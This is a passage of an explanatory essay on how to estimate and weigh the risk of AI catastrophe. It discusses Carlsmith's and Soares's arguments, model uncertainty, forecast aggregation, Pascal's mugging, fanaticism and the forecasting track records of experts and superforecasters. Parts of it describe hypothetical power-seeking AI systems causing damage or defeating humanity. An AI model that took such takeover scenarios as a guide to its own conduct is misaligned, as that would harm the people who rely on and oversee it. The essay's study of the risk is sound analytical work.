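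AI raises the same difficulty. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, then safety testing has failed, warnings have not been enough and the systems are very capable. Anyone estimating the chance that they go on to take control should picture that world, not today's world with the damage added. Carlsmith says things would look "dire" by then. The superforecasters who gave 5% may have carefully judged that people would still recover, or they may not have fully imagined the situation.

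People using this method also often leave out other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event requires ten steps that each have a 95% chance. Its true probability is about 60%, but a cautious person who puts every step at 80% will get about 11%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by adding more steps.

Carlsmith knew of these problems. He called his 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for that. He also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version, so the second estimate was not very independent of the first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who later led the work on *AI 2027*, gave the premises probabilities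 that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each one is correct and assumes that the earlier steps happened. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman for estimating the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) by multiplying, and Kaufman replied that his figures did assume the earlier steps. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had planned to sign up if the result was high enough. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method because people have little basis for estimating something large and uncertain directly, and thinking through the steps makes them less likely to underestimate what a plan requires.

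An argument with many steps doesn't have to give a low probability either. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), the blogger Liam Robins used eleven claims collected by the podcaster Liron Shapira, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", any one of which would be a reason not to expect doom. Robins multiplied his probabilities that the claims were false and got a 42% chance of doom. Eleven steps can give that result only if those probabilities average about 92%. Anyone who thinks 92% is too high for most of the steps will get a much lower answer.

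### When many things must go right

Nate Soares thinks arguments like Carlsmith's wrongly start from what must happen for catastrophe to occur. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of catastrophe in our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The company that builds the first very powerful system must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must have enough time to use them, without rivals forcing it to hurry or its own staff leaking the technology.

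An estimate of the risk can depend on whether it starts from a list of conditions for catastrophe or a list of conditions for survival. Suppose there are six conditions, each with a 65% chance of being met given the others. The chance that all six are met is about 7.5%, so the risk is about 7.5% if a catastrophe requires all of them and 92.5% if humanity's survival does.

Someone reasoning consistently would get the same risk whether they listed what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or what must go right to avoid one. But people who avoid extreme probabilities will tend to underestimate the risk with the first list and overestimate it with the second. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about the overestimate. For example, if there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true chance of 1%, the total risk is just under 10%. Someone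 who gives each route 10% because 1% sounds overconfident will get a total of 65%.

Soares expected to be accused of this mistake. He accepts that his conditions are correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the chances of meeting each condition, and adding more conditions can't push it below the chance that people turn out to be much more competent about AI than he expects. He considers such competence unlikely, and cites the American government's response to Covid-19 as an example of how badly institutions handle a warning.

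Carlsmith offers some evidence on the other side. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted nuclear weapons to spread more than they have, and countries have held back from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI partially paused and then proposed limits that nobody would enforce. This response doesn't fit either view perfectly.

A reader of Soares's post noticed a larger gap, which is that the list assumes, without stating it, that an early rogue system would defeat humanity. People who doubt this, like the sceptics who point out that AI depends on human mines and power stations, would not accept that survival requires so many successes. The choice of list therefore depends on what would happen if nobody took special care. It makes sense to list what must go wrong if the systems would usually be harmless or easy to stop, and what must go right if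 they would usually take over.

The forecaster Eli Lifland takes a position between Carlsmith and Soares. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that Carlsmith should ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether it avoids one. Humanity could survive until 2070 without reaching such a state and still be in danger. But this means Carlsmith's estimate for the period up to 2070 is too low only if thinking about lasting safety reveals risks that he overlooked.

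### The chance that the argument is wrong

However carefully people choose their premises, the argument itself may contain a mistake. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained how to allow for it at a time when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. Their formula is:

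P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we also need the chance that the argument is unsound and the probability of the catastrophe in that case.

Suppose a report estimates the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, and its argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) to the overall risk, making it about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the disaster did happen, the cause would almost certainly be something the report had got wrong.

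A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff also get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

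The same formula lowers very high estimates. The table assumes that each argument about AI has a 90% chance of being sound, and that the risk would be 2% if it were not:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Calculation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 2% | 4.7% |
| 99.99% | 0.9 × 99.99% + 0.1 × 2% | 90.2% |

The correction multiplies the lowest estimate, which is about as high as LeCun's could be, by 21. For the highest estimate, which matches Yampolskiy's, it raises humanity's chance of escape from 0.01% to 9.8%. It hardly changes an estimate of 5%. Holding either extreme estimate therefore requires much more trust in one's own reasoning than holding a moderate one. But if LeCun and Yampolskiy had already allowed for the possibility of error, correcting their figures would count that doubt twice.

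The correction pulls every estimate towards 2%, the risk assumed without the argument, rather than 50%. The result would be lower for someone who would put the risk at 0.001% if all the arguments about AI failed, and higher for someone who would put it at 20%. Choosing that figure raises the same problem as choosing a reference class, discussed earlier, and the formula doesn't solve it.

A second argument can reduce the doubt. Suppose a sceptic has two independent reasons to think the risk is 0.01%, each with a 10% chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is 1%, so the overall risk falls from 0.21% to 0.03%. This works only if the reasons are independent. The claims that AI will spread slowly and that people will have time to correct mistakes could both fail if progress is much faster than expected.

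Robins made a similar correction to his own 42%. He gave it 40% of the weight and the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050 the other 60%, which produced the 17.42% in his title. A year earlier, he had published an estimate of 3.38%. For that estimate, he had given the superforecasters 80% of the weight and made further deductions that he now considers mistaken. Applying his new method to his old figure of 37.5% would have given 15.5%. About two points of his fourteen-point increase therefore came from changing his mind about AI, and the rest from trusting his own estimate more.

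### Averaging uncertain premises

Even people who accept Carlsmith's six steps disagree about how to combine uncertain figures for them. Alex Bates, a health economist, addressed this problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), his entry in a Future Fund contest that offered prizes for changing the fund's estimates of AI risk. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, using a version of the argument that assumed somebody would build human-level AI. Multiplying the typical answer for each step gave an 18.7% risk that an out-of-control system would cause a catastrophe.

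Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random person's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in roughly 5%. The essay's headline figure, a summary of all the simulations, was 1.6%.

The results were mostly low because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. Adding a fifth step at 10% reduces this to 1.3%, while adding one at 100% leaves it at 13%.

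The dispute is about how to summarise the simulations. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so a few very low values can pull the result down a long way. A critic from the foundation behind the prize pointed out that the ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%, and argued that this was the right figure for a bet.

Suppose a coin toss has already decided whether a house has a 1% or a 49% chance of burning down, but nobody has seen the result. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 9%. But an insurer who charged $9 for every $100 of cover would lose money, because the average risk is 25%. The critic is right about this. For the same reason, a driver unsure about a bridge should use the average of the possible risks.

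Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for using the geometric mean to combine different people's forecasts, but that the spread of possible risks mattered more than either average. A homeowner would replace the wiring after learning that a notoriously bad electrician had installed it, but could relax if the electrician was good. On this view, it is worth spending money to find out whether AI is very dangerous or fairly safe, instead of preparing for a moderate risk that may not exist. This is good advice if the answer can be found in time, but people who must decide before it is found still need the average.

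A deeper problem, which Bates acknowledges, is that the simulations treat the answers to different steps as unrelated. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain. Suppose half the people in a survey give 10% for each of two steps and the other half give 90% for each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% for the first group and 81% for the second, an average of 41%. If a simulation mixes the optimists' answers with the pessimists', the same answers give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and the average falls to 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead lowers the estimate further, to about 13%.

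## How much should a small chance of an enormous loss weigh?

An insurer who charges according to the average risk is following a general rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives (0.01 × 8 billion). A policy that cut the chance to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, although it would have only a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction.

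Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a smaller example. One charity is certain to save one person, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation. The usual defence of choosing by expected value is that it works well over many choices. Someone who backed 500 independent long shots would save about 5,000 people on average, with less than a 1% chance of saving nobody, while choosing the safe charity each time would save 500. This defence is weaker for AI catastrophe because humanity can't average the risk of its own extinction over many attempts.

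The rule also makes some very low estimates matter. If Yann LeCun's figure is just under 0.01%, the expected loss is nearly 800,000 lives. Anyone who accepts both that figure and the rule needs a further reason to do nothing, such as doubt that any policy would reduce the risk.

### Pascal's mugging

Following the rule looks less sensible when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return ten times that amount the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which would be a good bet at those odds, but Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100.

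The mugger now claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values two happy days exactly twice as much as one. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic, so he hands over the wallet.

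Pascal could have repeated his earlier reply that bigger promises are less believable. This works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised amount rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), explained why it might not. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The number in the threat is far larger still, but it can be written in a few symbols. Favouring simple hypotheses therefore does not make the threat improbable enough to offset its size.

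Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but admitted he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI built to follow the rule strictly would let such threats override everything else. One reader objected that the stranger might just as easily kill the people because he got the money. Another pointed out that anyone who pays can be manipulated by whoever names the biggest number. These are good practical reasons to keep the five dollars. But the number is so large that, unless the expected deaths from paying and from refusing cancel almost perfectly, the tiny difference between them would still decide the matter.

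### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that this view is hard to accept but also hard to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability only 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and seems worth making. But after 50,000 trades, the person has a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

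Someone who thinks all the trades were wise is a fanatic, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Someone who would have stopped at some point is timid, meaning that beyond that point she would not accept even a slightly lower probability for any increase in the prize, however large. The remaining option is to say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that anyone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water must rank tea above water. The same three options arise when the devil offers years of suffering instead of happiness.

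A person who gives up transitivity can lose money. If she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, she would pay a little to trade A for B, B for C and then C for A, and end up with what she started with.

Timidity has stranger implications. The natural explanation is that value has an upper limit, so more of a good thing hardly counts once there is enough of it. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of our actions would then depend on events we can't affect. Rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could be almost worthless because life had gone very well in remote galaxies long ago. They find a limit on how bad things can get even less believable, since another year of misery seems to matter no less when others have already suffered.

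*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) concludes that fanaticism is the easiest of these views to accept. Wilkinson considers a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Most people would prevent the death, but Wilkinson doesn't trust that reaction because people judge small probabilities poorly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

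He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two worse implications. Either their choice between two gambles can change when all the prizes are made larger by the same factor, or they must treat a tiny difference in probability as more important than any prize.

The main objection to fanaticism is that it can make people pay for nothing. Kosonen describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game creates two happy lives if the first head comes on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end), although every actual game creates a finite number. A fanatic therefore prefers a new game to any result she could get. Suppose she owns a better version, which always creates one extra life. Whatever the result, she would pay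 $100 to exchange it for a new ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 in advance to stop herself, although she could have kept the better game for free by refusing to trade. Kosonen notes that philosophers dispute whether we can learn anything about finite cases from such infinite ones.

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he argues, people will needlessly end up poor and "on death's door" in cases like the mugging. He reasons partly that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson accepts this for choices about one's own life but finds it less convincing for moral choices, because so many people make them that the long shots can average out.

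Anyone applying a rule of this kind also has trouble deciding what counts as one possibility. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the large number is a million, a player wins about $500,000 on average and can lose only $1. But each result has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who ignored every result that unlikely would have nothing left to consider. A 1% chance of AI catastrophe can similarly be divided into many scenarios, each with a specific weapon and date, and each could be less likely than 1 in 10,000.

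Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This version would handle Pruss's game correctly and would treat AI catastrophe scenarios as a group. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like a fanatic's or to circular preferences.

### Does concern about AI depend on fanaticism?

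Most people who worry about AI catastrophe don't need fanaticism to justify their concern, because their estimates of the risk are far from tiny. The table compares some of the estimates discussed earlier with three thresholds for ignoring small probabilities, listed in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The naturalist Buffon chose his threshold in the 18th century because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that sensible people ignore.

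| Threshold for ignoring a risk, or estimate of the risk from AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| LeCun: AI wipes out humanity | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Median superforecaster in 2022: extinction by 2100 | about 1 in 260 |
| Median AI researcher in 2023: extinction or similar loss of power | 1 in 20 |

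Even the superforecasters' figure is about 38 times Buffon's threshold. LeCun's figure is below that threshold, but he would have to be extraordinarily confident to go below Monton's. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misuse the term for any argument with high stakes, whatever the probability. A sceptic who dismisses concern about a 5% risk as Pascal's mugging makes this mistake, though he could still argue that 5% is much too high.

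People concerned about AI catastrophe don't need to count future generations either. When American regulators weigh the cost of a safety rule, they value preventing one death at more than $10 million. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 of them in expectation. By the regulators' standard, that would be worth more than $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. The weak point of this calculation is the assumed cut in risk, because nobody has shown that any particular policy would reduce the risk by that much.

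The probability becomes tiny again when one person asks how much she can reduce the risk. Suppose 10,000 safety researchers together reduce it by one percentage point. On average, each reduces it by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. One in a million is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so a researcher who followed either would ignore her own contribution. If they all did so, the whole percentage point would be lost. Voters are in a similar position, since one vote almost never decides an election. People who want to ignore tiny probabilities can avoid this result by judging what the group achieves together, but they then need to explain why they wouldn't also judge a crowd as a group when each person in it pays a mugger.

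According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen thinks the case for protecting the far future would still hold if we ignored small probabilities, and she rejects the argument that one person's effect is too small to count. But counting every small effect has awkward results. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, claiming no magic and relying only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions could affect it. Someone who has spent years studying how AI systems fail has evidence that her work is more likely to help than harm, while the stranger has no comparable evidence about buying the pint.

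### Counting future people

Some arguments for reducing the risk count everyone who could live if humanity survived. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for 100 years, which makes 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives. With numbers like these, even LeCun's estimate could justify enormous sacrifices.

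David Thorstad, the philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, has several objections to such calculations. One is that a high risk makes the future less valuable, because humanity probably won't live to enjoy it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on). Removing all the risk from this century alone would raise the average to five. The gain is one century, and it would be the same if the risk were 1% in every century. A century of human life is a great deal, but it is far less than a billion years.

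The usual reply is that the present is especially dangerous and that the risk will fall if humanity gets through it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one. Removing this century's risk then raises the expected number of centuries from 800 to 1,000. Some people who worry about AI expect such a fall because an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low, and he doubts that greater wisdom or settlements in space would achieve this. The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* questions a related assumption in such calculations, that a cut in near-term risk raises the expected value of the entire future in proportion.

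Thorstad also argues that the required improvement is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the average risk of extinction per century would have to be below about 2 in a million. Preventing one disaster would not make every later century that safe. He adds that many calculations assume the largest population Earth could support, although birth rates are falling and the actual population may be much smaller.

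Defenders can reply that nobody knows the future is short. Even if Bostrom's 10^16 people have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, the expected number is ten trillion. This is a fair use of expected value, but the less likely the large future is, the closer the argument comes to fanaticism. The case based on people alive today does not have this problem.

### Do small disasters predict enormous ones?

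How much attention the worst disasters deserve also depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose disasters that kill 1,000 people happen once a year. If disasters ten times as deadly are 100 times as rare, those that kill 10,000 people add only 100 expected deaths a year, and those that kill 100,000 add ten. If instead disasters ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, those two sizes add 2,000 and 4,000 expected deaths a year, so the rarest and largest disasters account for most of the expected harm. Both patterns have what statisticians call a fat tail, because extreme cases become rarer fairly slowly. Human height has a thin tail, where a few people are over seven feet tall but nobody is twelve feet tall.

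In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman used fat tails to prove what he called a dismal theorem about climate change. Scientists have limited data on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes makes the tail fat. He also assumed that the harm of losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. Together, the fat tail and this assumption make the expected loss infinite, so society should be willing to pay almost anything to prevent it.

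Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the infinite result depends on treating catastrophe as infinitely bad, which people don't do when they accept small risks for ordinary benefits. Any limit on the loss makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman accepted this but pointed out that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen. For AI, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive are a natural limit for anyone who doesn't count future generations. An infinite expected loss is also useless for choosing between policies, because if a little of the fat tail remains under each policy, the expected loss is infinite under all of them.

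*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay on the site From the New World, disputes the assumption that AI risk has a fat tail. It responds to people who doubt every specific story about AI catastrophe but still think the chance must be at least 1% because smaller disasters have happened. The essay points out that the chance of an extreme result can shrink very fast as a system grows. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion.

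The disaster figures above support part of this objection. Extinction is about seven tenfold increases in deaths beyond a disaster that kills 1,000 people. If disasters become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase, the chance of extinction in a century is about one in a trillion. If they become only five times rarer, it is about 0.13%. Even a fat tail therefore doesn't guarantee a 1% risk, and a record of small disasters gives us little idea of the chance of an enormous one unless we know how fast the tail falls.

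But the coins give such tiny probabilities only because they land independently. If 39 coins always copied the first, all 40 would land heads half the time. Millions of copies of one AI model are closer to the copying coins, because they share the same training and so may share faults. One reader of the essay also said his low estimate came from adding up specific dangers, such as a system trained on the wrong goal or a person who deliberately builds a destructive one. The coin example doesn't refute that method, because it doesn't assume that anything imaginable deserves a 1% probability.

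### Probability neglect and the cost of caution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment he cites, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. The probability affected participants' offers much less when the outcome frightened them.

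Extinction is more frightening than an electric shock, so people may react the same way to the image of it whether the chance is 10% or 0.001%. This differs from scope insensitivity, which concerns the size of a loss, not its probability. But Wilkinson's examples of people who treat a 1% chance as zero suggest that ignoring probability can make people too calm as well as too alarmed, as when someone hears "5%" and thinks "it won't happen".

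Sunstein also criticises the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to restrict anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. He argues that restrictions can cause serious harm too, so the principle rules out both imposing them and not imposing them, and people can apply it only by overlooking some of the dangers. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medicines or leave the technology to less careful developers in another country.

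An expected-value calculation can compare the deaths caused by delaying AI with the deaths a delay might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to about three million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.0375 percentage points, since 0.0375% of eight billion people is three million. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should therefore support the delay, while someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% should oppose it, because even eliminating that risk would save only 800,000 lives in expectation. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, and a smaller effect on the risk would weaken it.

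In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider the cost of preventing them. This fits AI better than the strong principle, although people who trust the estimates of AI risk would say the probability is not completely unknown.

### "Probably not" in early 2020

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese government closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, to contain a new coronavirus. In the following weeks many commentators in other countries said the virus would probably not become a disaster there and that influenza was a greater danger. If they thought the chance of a severe pandemic was 10%, "probably not" was an accurate summary of their forecast but poor advice. The World Health Organization later estimated the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in its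 first two years. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 1.5 million lives, enough to justify ordering tests and protective equipment at once.

Sunstein made a version of this mistake himself. In a column on 28 February, he blamed probability neglect for much of the public's fear and wrote that many people were more scared than they had reason to be. Most Americans did have little chance of catching the virus that week, but that was compatible with a substantial chance of a pandemic by April. Four weeks later, he argued that the numbers justified costly precautions.

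Face masks were another case of confusing a forecast with a decision. Many experts said early on that the evidence that masks protected the public was too weak. Officials had a good reason to save medical masks for hospitals, which were running short of them. But weak evidence was not a good reason to advise against homemade masks, because they cost very little and could have prevented many infections if they worked.

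Covid is also a convenient example for people arguing for caution, because the disaster happened. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. Several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. If officials act whenever the chance of a pandemic is 10%, about nine in ten of their alarms will be false, and each will bring similar expense and harm. Acting is still worthwhile if that expense and harm are less than a tenth of the harm it would prevent in a real pandemic. Health officials can base the 10% estimate partly on records of earlier outbreaks, but governments deciding how much to spend on AI safety have no such records.

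## Who has predicted AI better so far?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe, but both concerned people and sceptics have made other predictions that can now be checked. Many were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. A good record of predicting benchmark results is some reason to trust a person's understanding of AI, though perhaps not their judgement of the danger.

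### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
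| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four measures, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The evidence for the experts' view of AI is therefore much weaker than the odds of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent.

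The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed 10,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

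Individual participants in either group did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, so these scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of catastrophe forecasts. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

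The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI, and found correlations close to zero. People who expected catastrophe had been about as accurate as people who dismissed it.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor. In 2021 he asked professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores, and the actual MATH score fell in "the far right tail" of their predictions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers' predictions had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Grey and Segerie, however, say the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

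These errors were about capability, the first step in the case for concern, so they don't show that the same people underestimated the danger. The superforecasters who reviewed Joseph Carlsmith's argument already thought people would probably build very capable AI, and becoming certain of it would raise their estimate of the overall risk only from 1% to 1.4%. Their doubts were about how much damage would follow, which mathematics benchmarks don't measure. Faster progress could still raise their estimate, because governments would have less time to respond.

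### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

The best recent test of how well people worried about AI catastrophe predict AI is a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. It asked people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Three-quarters of the 421 respondents saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030.

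| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
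| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though it helped that OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to about 24%, and forecasts of that score made before the announcement were much too low. The respondents did not exaggerate progress in general. They overestimated one benchmark, underestimated two and expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They most clearly overestimated how worried other people would become.

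Their forecasts of danger were less accurate. OpenAI rates its models' ability to cause several kinds of harm, and survey respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so a common scoring method squares the gap between each estimate and 100% and averages the results, with lower scores being better. The median estimates score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

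Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI assigned the ratings itself. When it first rated a model high for biology, in July 2025, it said the rating was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The result is weak evidence against the idea that worried people always overestimate danger, but it doesn't show that they estimate it well.

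Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. No comparable group of sceptics took the survey, so it can't show which side would have predicted better. It also covered only a year, and a person can predict next year's test scores by extending the recent trend, without understanding what more powerful systems would do.

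### Superforecasters change their minds

In mid-2025, superforecasters still expected less AI progress than experts did. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reported a small survey about whether AI would help speed up its own development. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of progress would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

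The gap has since narrowed, and on some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asked in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people in both groups changed their answers by no more than a point.

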